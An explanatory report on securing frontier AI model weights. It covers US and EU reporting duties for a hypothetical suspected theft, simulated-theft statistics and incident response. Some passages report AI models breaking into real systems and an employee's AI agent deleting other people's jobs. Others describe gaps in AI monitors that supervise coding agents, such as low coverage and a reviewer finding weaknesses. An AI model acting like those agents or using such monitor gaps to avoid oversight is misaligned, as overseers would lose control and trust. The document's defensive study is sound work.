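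The original version of New York's RAISE Act covered models that passed both the 10^26 threshold and a cost of $100 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and signed the amendments on March 27, 2026. These replaced much of the act's text with language from California's law, including a revenue test for large developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Large developers will have to publish and follow a risk framework, according to the law firm Davis Polk.

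The main difference is the deadline for reporting incidents, which is 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. New York's Department of Financial Services can write further rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), so the requirements may become more detailed after the law takes effect. The state attorney general can sue violators, but private individuals cannot, as the insurance publisher IRMI notes. The fines in the table are the ones Hochul's office announced in December 2025.

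### Federal measures and rules about release

Congress has not passed a comprehensive AI law, and no general federal rule sets how well a developer must protect its model weights. The federal measures of 2026 mainly concern the release of models. An executive order in June called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before they are released. The order explicitly does not require licensing.

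On June 12, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) concluded that the United States now has a licensing system in practice. According to The Information, the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework in early November, so developers could not look up its conditions.

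Rules on who may use a model and when are separate from rules on how well the developer must guard the weights, including those of models it never releases. After an order to withdraw a model, the weights remain on the developer's servers and need the same protection as before. Giving government testers early access adds another party for the developer to record in its asset register.

Rules on releasing a model and rules on protecting it from theft often sit in the same document. The Code of Practice puts staged access to a model under its safety commitment and protection from theft under its security commitment. SB 53 requires developers to publish a report when they deploy a model and to describe how they guard unreleased weights. In July 2026, Anthropic argued for a release rule that would make testing mandatory for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. A model could pass every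 test and still be easy to steal.

### A suspected copy with no harm yet

On Monday, December 7, 2026, the invented developer's logs show that 560 gigabytes left one of its servers for an unknown address over the weekend. That is the size of a compressed copy of the weights, but the server also held experimental data of about the same size. Nobody has found the model online, and there is no sign of any injury.

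| Law | Does the developer have to report? | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, if the developer has signed the Code | Yes, on the safer reading | The AI Office, and national authorities where applicable | December 12 |
| AI Act, if it has not signed | Arguably not until harm follows | The same | Without undue delay once the duty arises |
| SB 53 | No, because nobody has died or suffered an injury | California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovering a theft that has led to death or injury |
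| RAISE Act | No, because it does not apply until January 1 | New York's Department of Financial Services | 72 hours, for incidents that the law covers |
| Federal measures | No general duty | Nobody | None |

A signatory of the Code has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model, and the Code gives the exfiltration of weights as an example. The definition also covers unauthorised access to stored weights, even if the intruder did not exfiltrate them. The same deadline applies if the signatory suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that its model and the breach are connected.

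The developer's lawyers could still argue that no duty arises, because that phrase is about a suspected link to a breach, while here the breach itself is uncertain. The AI Act's definitions also take priority over the Code's. The Act (AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, 2024) defines a serious incident as one that leads to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations. A theft that has harmed nobody may not meet that definition. But the Code's rule on exfiltration would have little purpose if it applied only after such harm, so the developer should report.

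The first report can be incomplete, as long as the developer records what it does not yet know. The developer then sends an update at least every four weeks, so the next one is due by January 9. It sends a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. If the missing data turns out to be the experimental files, the developer may still have had a near miss, which the Code treats as a possible reason to revise the risk report the developer gave the AI Office.

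Under California's SB 53, the theft of model weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury". A criminal group could therefore hold stolen weights for a year without hurting anyone, and the developer would not have to tell the state. SB 53 sets a shorter, 24-hour deadline for reporting critical safety incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Read literally, that rule does not cover such a theft either, because a theft that has hurt nobody is not yet a critical safety incident.

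The whistleblower provisions of California's statute use a wider definition that includes thefts causing property damage. This definition helps determine which employees are protected, but it does not extend the duty to report. New York adopted so much of California's text that its law probably has the same gap.

Two other parts of SB 53 do matter on December 7. The developer must keep any promise in its published framework to notify somebody of a suspected theft. It also may not make materially false or misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk, so it should stop telling customers that its weights are secure until it knows what left the server. Contracts with customers and cloud hosts may require notice as well, and so may privacy law if the missing files contain personal data.

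The developer should decide in advance how to handle uncertain cases. For instance, it could notify the AI Office whenever its security team has not ruled out a copy by the end of the third day. That leaves two days to write the report and keeps the developer from spending all five debating what "reasonable likelihood" means.

### Should governments make security mandatory?

Supporters of mandatory security base their case on the harm that a theft does to people outside the company. In the earlier example, only that harm justified spending $23 million a year on SL3. A fine can change the company's calculation if it is large and likely enough. California's maximum of $1 million per violation would hardly affect it, while a fine of 3% of the developer's turnover would be $18 million.

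Arnold (2025), in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, argues on national security grounds that a government that waits for a disaster will act too late, because secure data centres take years to build and models improve within months. Under Arnold's proposed tiers, low-risk models would remain unregulated, while developers of the riskiest would need government-audited data centres and staff with federal clearances. The argument is strongest for models that a state would want to steal, and much weaker when an equally capable model is already free to download.

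Opponents reply that developers already want to keep their models away from rivals, and that regulation costs money and slows research. Competition does give developers a reason to prevent their own commercial losses, but not harm to others. The objection about money and delay is harder to dismiss, since even the voluntary programmes described earlier took engineers away from other work.

Rules also go out of date quickly. If better methods kept halving the computing needed for a given performance about every eight months, matching a model that took 10^26 operations when SB 53 came into force would take about an eighth as many two years later, and the developer of the newer model would fall outside the law. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year but can only recommend changes. Europe had a related problem with Article 15. It set a date for the duties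 before the standards behind them were ready, and later delayed them.

A law is less likely to become outdated if it specifies the attackers that a developer must withstand and leaves the choice of tools open. The Code of Practice comes close to this approach because, although its list of measures may become outdated, signatories can substitute better ones without waiting for an amendment.

Security requirements are hard on smaller developers, and no threshold removes that problem. SL3, at $23 million a year, would cost the invented developer about 4% of its revenue, but it would cost a company that earns $50 million 46%. SB 53 spares such companies most of its duties. But the owner's revenue doesn't matter to someone stealing a model, and California's legislators acknowledged that smaller companies may one day pose catastrophic risks too. Subsidised secure computing might be better than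 either exempting small companies or imposing costs they cannot afford.

**Mandatory disclosure**, the middle position, requires developers to publish their safety and security practices but lets them choose what those practices are. This approach appealed to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in 2025. He explains in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that nobody then knew exactly what form the risks would take, and that a detailed law might have created pointless work while missing the real dangers. By June 2026, after Mythos Preview had shown what AI could do in cyberattacks, Amodei wanted binding rules, including strong security standards for weights, regular penetration testing and prompt incident reports. Anthropic already spends heavily on security, so such rules would cost it less than some of its competitors.

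Disclosure shows outsiders which attackers a developer does not plan to defend against, and it makes false claims punishable. As Arnold objects, disclosure does not stop spies. Publishing too much can even help them, so the Code's arrangement of a full report for the regulator and a summary for the public is better than publication alone.

The most useful change to the American laws would be for California to require confidential reports of suspected weight theft. The state already exempts incident reports from its public records law, so the reports would not alert other thieves. This small change would add little work for developers that already have to tell the AI Office, and it would not dictate how anyone protects a model.

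### Help with classified threats

Developers cannot prepare for attack methods they don't know about, and many of RAND's experts thought most major state attacks stay secret. Arnold and Amodei want government and developers to work together against the strongest attackers. An agency that knows how a foreign intelligence service breaks into data centres could warn every developer at once. This would cost far less than each developer discovering the method after a theft.

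This kind of help does not depend on a mandate, but it has practical limits. Only people with security clearances can receive classified details, and a company with many foreign-born engineers may have few who qualify. An agency can partly get around this by giving an unclassified instruction, such as to replace a certain network device, without explaining how it knows. Developers also need to trust the agency. After the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, a developer may hesitate to describe its weaknesses to a government that can also stop its sales. A legal limit on using these disclosures in decisions about release would make it easier for developers to share them.

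## Checking that the controls work and responding when they fail

The invented developer now has a target of SL3, a set of controls and a published framework. Its head of security tells the board that the weights are safe from criminals and insiders. The board members can't inspect the servers themselves, so they have to rely on evidence that others collected.

### What each kind of evidence can show

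| Evidence | What it can show | What it usually leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Policy document | Which attackers the organisation plans to stop, and who is responsible | Whether anyone follows the policy |
| Certificate or audit report | That an outside auditor checked certain controls, on a date or over a period | Systems outside the scope, and the strength of attacker the controls can stop |
| Penetration test | Flaws that hired experts found in systems they had permission to attack | Systems and methods that the client put off limits |
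| Simulated theft | Whether a hired team could take a dummy file, and whether anyone noticed | Routes the team did not try, and attackers with far more time and money |
| Outside review with access to unpublished material | Whether the evidence supports the organisation's conclusions | Subjects outside the review, and facts that nobody gave the reviewers |
| Incident records | Which controls have failed in practice | Attacks that nobody noticed |

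A company can also follow a standard without an auditor. In its February risk report, Anthropic described its security programme as an attempt to "broadly align" with ISO/IEC 27001, ISO/IEC 42001 and SOC 2 Type 2, an American scheme in which an auditor tests whether controls worked over a period of months. Anthropic was describing its own effort, not reporting an auditor's finding.

A penetration test, like a certificate, can only show what falls within its scope. In the talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Ladish (2024), a former member of Anthropic's security team, described two attacks that a narrow test would miss. The hacking group Lapsus$ first got into the chipmaker Nvidia by deceiving people, then took source code and the usernames and passwords of 71,000 employees. A test that forbids contact with staff would not cover such deception. Chinese attackers stole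 plans for the F-35 fighter partly by breaking into less secure companies that worked on it, and a test of the main contractor's network would not cover those companies.

A simulated theft tests detection and response as well as the barriers. The developer puts a 2-terabyte dummy file beside the real weights, and a hired team tries to get it out by any legal means, without most of the security staff knowing about the exercise. But a team of five working for six weeks puts in 30 person-weeks, while RAND's OC4 attacker has 100 people for a year, which is about 170 times as much work. The hired team also can't threaten an engineer's family. Passing is therefore some evidence that a developer can stop criminals, but very little evidence that it can stop states.

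Outside reviewers can check claims that the public cannot. For a pilot risk report, Anthropic (2025) showed METR all the text it had removed from the public version and asked whether the removals were appropriate. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* covers a later report. METR received a draft of Anthropic's internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions, and tried to mark each conclusion that relied on unpublished evidence. Readers can then see where they are trusting METR's judgement. METR's review was about AI speeding up AI research, so it doesn't provide evidence about the theft of weights.

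The company under review usually also decides what the reviewers see. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) conceded a similar limit in Anthropic's own long reports, writing that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, read this as an admission that a long report might be incomplete. Amodei proposes placing independent evaluators inside AI companies with access like an employee's. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, according to Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development*. Such evaluators could choose their own questions, but their mandate would need to include weight security. thezvi noted that when Anthropic published its August risk report, its oversight trust had not used its power to request an outside review.

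Incident records are the best evidence that a control has failed, but an empty record is poor evidence that it works, because it could mean either good security or poor detection. Ladish argued that most state attacks go undetected, citing leaked lists of NSA targets, many of which never appeared in public disclosures.

A record is also hard to interpret unless the organisation states what it searched. After Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into real systems, Rep. Casar's office complained in a follow-up letter that the company had not fully explained which period, models and kinds of test its search of 141,006 runs covered, or whether the three incidents it found were the only ones. Anthropic later found a fourth incident.

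### Twenty simulated thefts, all detected

Suppose the hired team carries out 20 independent simulated thefts and the developer detects all of them. The system's true detection rate could still be below 100%, because a system that misses some thefts can detect 20 in a row by luck.

If the true miss rate is *m*, the chance of detecting all 20 is (1 − *m*)^20. To find the highest miss rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence, set this chance equal to 5%:

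(1 − *m*)^20 = 0.05, so *m* = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.14

The developer could therefore be missing up to about 14% of such thefts. At that rate, a thief who made five independent attempts would have a 53% chance of evading the detectors at least once. Running more tests reduces the uncertainty only slowly.

| Simulated thefts, all detected | Highest plausible miss rate at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 2 | 78% |
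| 5 | 45% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 37 | 8% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

The calculation applies only to thefts like those in the test. If all 20 attempts went through the network, the result doesn't show whether the developer would detect a contractor copying files to a portable drive. If the team instead spreads its 20 attempts over RAND's nine groups of routes, it makes about two in each, and a miss rate of 78% is still plausible for a group in which it detects both. A real attacker may also use a route that nobody tested. The developer should test the routes its most likely attackers would use, and should treat one undetected theft as more informative than 20 detected ones.

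Anthropic's tests of a different control show how small such samples can be. The control is an AI supervisor that looks for harmful actions by the company's own AI coding agents. In Anthropic's February report, the supervisor caught all 37 attacks in one set of simple examples and 91% of 187 subtler artificial ones. In the only test based on real transcripts, which researchers had edited to include harmful actions, it caught five out of five. That result is compatible with a miss rate of 45%. The tests also left out the next stage, in which another model discards likely false alarms and could discard a correct alarm by mistake.

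A monitor can detect incidents only in the traffic it checks. According to ai.rud.is, by August one of Anthropic's monitors was checking a quarter of the important actions by common coding agents, but only 0.2% of some other internal traffic. The cyber incidents that led Anthropic to raise its risk rating all occurred in that other traffic. If a monitor has a 0.2% chance of checking each exchange, it has about an 18% chance of checking at least one in an incident of 100 exchanges. An employee of METR spent three weeks attacking the monitoring system and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has fixed.

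### The December 2026 assessment of OpenAI and Anthropic

On December 4, 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3, the security level meant to stop criminal groups and insiders. It cited security assessments and two people familiar with the matter. According to Daily Sabah, Reuters could not independently verify the report.

The rating alone doesn't show which SL3 requirements each company missed. A company might fall short because of one cloud host, or because too many of its employees can copy the weights, and these problems need different remedies. The rating also doesn't show that anyone has stolen a model. Ynet, an Israeli news site, noted that the report contained no evidence of successful theft by Chinese hackers.

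Brianna Rosen, who once worked for the White House's National Security Council and has researched security at both companies, supported the low rating on the record. In *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*, Gupta quotes Rosen as saying the companies were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". Better protection would mean isolating systems from outside networks, controlling suppliers more tightly and giving fewer employees access, all of which could slow research. Rosen also thought the companies would need classified threat assessments and expert help from the government. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser who once led intelligence operations at the NSA, said the companies could do much more and should be required to.

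Anthropic replied that it had invested significantly in protecting its weights, that defending against states would take more investment, and that companies and governments had to work on it together. Its spokesperson also cited the delayed training run and the stricter limits on its development computers. OpenAI did not respond immediately. ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026) later reported that OpenAI had replied that model security was one of its main priorities and that it used several layers of protection, including AI tools. As reported, neither reply disputed the rating.

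Most of the coverage concerned Chinese hackers, but Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards already excluded advanced state attackers from their scope. The company had said in February that stopping such attackers would take more investment than it had yet made. In August it repeated the exclusion and added that no developer of leading models met the standard needed to stop them.

It is more surprising that the companies may not fully meet SL3, because that level does not require protection against states. One possible explanation for Anthropic is that its own standard, ASL-3, excludes "sophisticated" insiders, whereas RAND's SL3 does not, so the company could meet ASL-3 without meeting SL3.

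Progress since 2024 is hard to measure. That February, Ladish guessed that most leading laboratories were between SL2 and SL3, which is close to the new rating. Both judgements are too rough to show whether the companies improved a little or not at all. But attackers now have better tools, and the weights are worth more to them.

### Whether cloud employees count as excluded insiders

An exclusion is useful to a board only if the board can tell whom it covers. Anthropic's definition of a sophisticated insider depends on access to "systems that process model weights". Anthropic's models run in data centres owned by Amazon, Google and Microsoft. In an online exchange, a critic and a member of Anthropic's staff disagreed about whether those companies' employees fit the definition.

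| | Broad reading | Narrow reading |
|---|---|---|
| Who is a sophisticated insider | Anyone who can reach the machines, including some technicians and executives at the cloud companies | Only people with permission to use the weights themselves |
| Cloud employees without that permission | Outside the scope of ASL-3 | Within the scope of ASL-3 |
| Consequence | Anthropic may be keeping its commitment, but the commitment excludes perhaps hundreds of people at other companies | Anthropic has to be highly protected against these people |

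The critic interpreted the definition broadly, while the staff member had interpreted it narrowly and believed that Anthropic met the narrower standard. Even after asking colleagues, the staff member did not know why the company had worded the definition that way.

They also disagreed about the facts. The critic argued that a moderately skilled team with unlimited access to a typical server could extract the weights while the server was running the model. Another participant replied that physical access to a machine doesn't necessarily let someone read its memory. Amazon, for example, designed its Nitro servers so that none of its staff can read customers' data, and the security company NCC Group examined the design and found no gaps that would undermine this.

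The broad reading fits the published words better, because the definition mentions systems rather than permission to use weights, but the narrow reading makes more sense as a security goal. Working near the machines should not make a cloud company's technician an acceptable risk. Amazon's design provides good evidence of protection against an administrator who tries to read the memory remotely, but weaker evidence of protection against someone who can take the hardware apart.

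The hypothetical developer can avoid the dispute by listing the jobs its policy covers. The policy could include the host's technicians, administrators and executives in the scope of SL3, and specify which of them the contract allows near the machines. If the developer can't defend against one of these groups, it should name the group as an exclusion so that the board can decide whether to accept the risk.

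### Signs of a programme that exists only on paper

**The policy doesn't specify any attackers.** Nobody can test a promise of "industry-leading security". The board should ask which attackers the programme is meant to stop and which it leaves out. For the hypothetical developer, a good answer would include the 60 employees who can open the file containing the model's weights.

Each exception to a control needs an owner, a reason and a date on which it ends automatically. The setting that turned off Anthropic's biological-weapons filters on contractor platforms lasted eleven months because it had no end date that would have forced someone to renew it. A company of 400 people that reports no exceptions has probably not looked for them.

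**Some access leaves no record.** When an employee's AI agent at Anthropic deleted other people's jobs, the company could not reconstruct what had happened because it was not logging that employee's use of AI. In February, a small minority of employees had opted out of the AI supervisor, some because they worked with private user data. Privacy is a good reason to restrict who can read the logs, but it does not justify keeping no logs at all. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic's monitoring in August still did not cover every employee or all use of its sensitive clusters.

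A response plan that nobody has rehearsed may list a duty officer who has left the organization, or depend on a server administrator who is the main suspect. The invented developer can find such mistakes by calling the duty officer at 3 a.m. on a Sunday and asking them to disconnect the protected network from the internet. The hospital group can switch off its assistant for a morning to check whether clerks can still book patients.

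A board member can check for several of these problems in an hour by picking a day from the previous month and asking for a list of every request to access the model weights that day, with the approver's name and the reason for each. If staff need a week to assemble the list, they would also be slow to assemble it after a theft.

### Responding to a suspected theft

The 560 gigabytes that left the hypothetical developer's server over a weekend may be a compressed copy of the weights or experimental files of similar size. The developer should respond in the following order, although some steps will overlap.

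1. **Contain.** The head of security blocks all outbound traffic from the protected network, ends every open session on the server and suspends the accounts that used it. The team disconnects the server but leaves it switched on, because turning it off would erase its memory, which may hold the intruder's programs and keys. Cutting off the intruder does not repair the flaw. After containing the contractors' misuse of a stolen access key, Anthropic also closed the route the same day, according to The Next Web.
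2. **Preserve evidence.** The team copies the server's memory and disks, and stops the automatic deletion of network logs, access approvals and door records. It asks the cloud host to do the same. The copies go to a place that the server's administrators can't reach, since one of them may be the thief. The team records a fingerprint of each copy so that it can later prove that nobody changed it.
3. **Establish what left.** File size alone can't distinguish the weights from the experimental data. The storage logs may be able to, because compressing the weights means reading all 2 terabytes, while copying the experimental files means reading only 560 gigabytes. The team should use the central logs, since an intruder could have altered those on the server.
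4. **Notify.** The chief executive and the owners of affected risks hear on the first day, by phone or another channel that an intruder in the email system can't read. The cloud hosts and the police or a security agency come next, because they may hold evidence that the developer lacks. Legal deadlines can run out before the investigation ends, so the first report should separate what the developer knows from what it suspects.
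5. **Reassess risks.** The developer reopens every entry in its register that assumes nobody has the weights, starting with biological weapons. It keeps the next model away from the affected network until it has found and closed the route.

The speed of the transfer also makes it almost certain that the data left by a route the developer's bandwidth cap did not cover. The cap limits all outbound traffic to 20 megabits per second. At that speed, a connection can carry about 558 gigabytes from Friday at 6 p.m. to Monday at 8 a.m., and only if no customer uses the model all weekend. The developer has a failed control to repair even if the missing files turn out to be harmless.

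If the evidence remains unclear, the developer should plan as though the thief has the weights. Planning for a theft that did not happen wastes some money and staff time, but wrongly assuming that the weights are safe would leave the biological weapons assessment wrong for as long as the stolen copy exists.

A thief who has the weights can also use them to develop jailbreaks. The developer's monitoring won't detect attempts on the thief's own machines, and a prompt that works there may also work on the public service. The developer should watch for new kinds of jailbreak and consider tightening its classifiers.

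The developer should add a test for the cause, whatever it turns out to be. After the break-ins by its models, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release checks had not revealed misalignment this severe. It added new checks, including a deliberately misconfigured hacking exercise that a model cannot solve within the rules. The developer in the example can likewise have its hired team repeat the weekend transfer with a dummy file.

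### Why new passwords cannot recall copied weights

Changing passwords has no effect on a stolen copy of the weights, because the thief can run the model without logging in to the developer's systems. Copying also leaves the original file in place, so finding it intact doesn't show that nobody has copied it.

The developer should still change passwords and replace access keys at once, because the thief may otherwise come back for the next model, the training methods or the customer data. If the thief publishes the file, the developer can ask websites to remove it but cannot delete copies that people have already downloaded.

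Encryption helps if the thief took an encrypted file without its key. The developer must then protect or destroy the old key, because re-encrypting its own copy under a new key does not change the stolen one. The stolen copy may still become readable later. In the week of the Financial Times story, the NSA warned that undisclosed discoveries by AI companies posed a significant threat to encryption, though US authorities said the risk was neither immediate nor widespread. ProtoThema also reports concern that foreign intelligence services are collecting encrypted data now in the hope of reading it later. The developer should record which encryption method protected the file and set a date to review whether that method is still secure.

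The hospital group has the same problem with patient records. After an intruder saves 4,000 summaries, closing the clerk's account prevents further loss but does not retrieve the summaries. The group can replace any passwords or access codes they contained, but not the diagnoses. To warn the right patients, it needs to know which records the intruder opened. Some cloud hosts keep no conversations for some models, so the group should keep its own log of every record the assistant opens and for whom.
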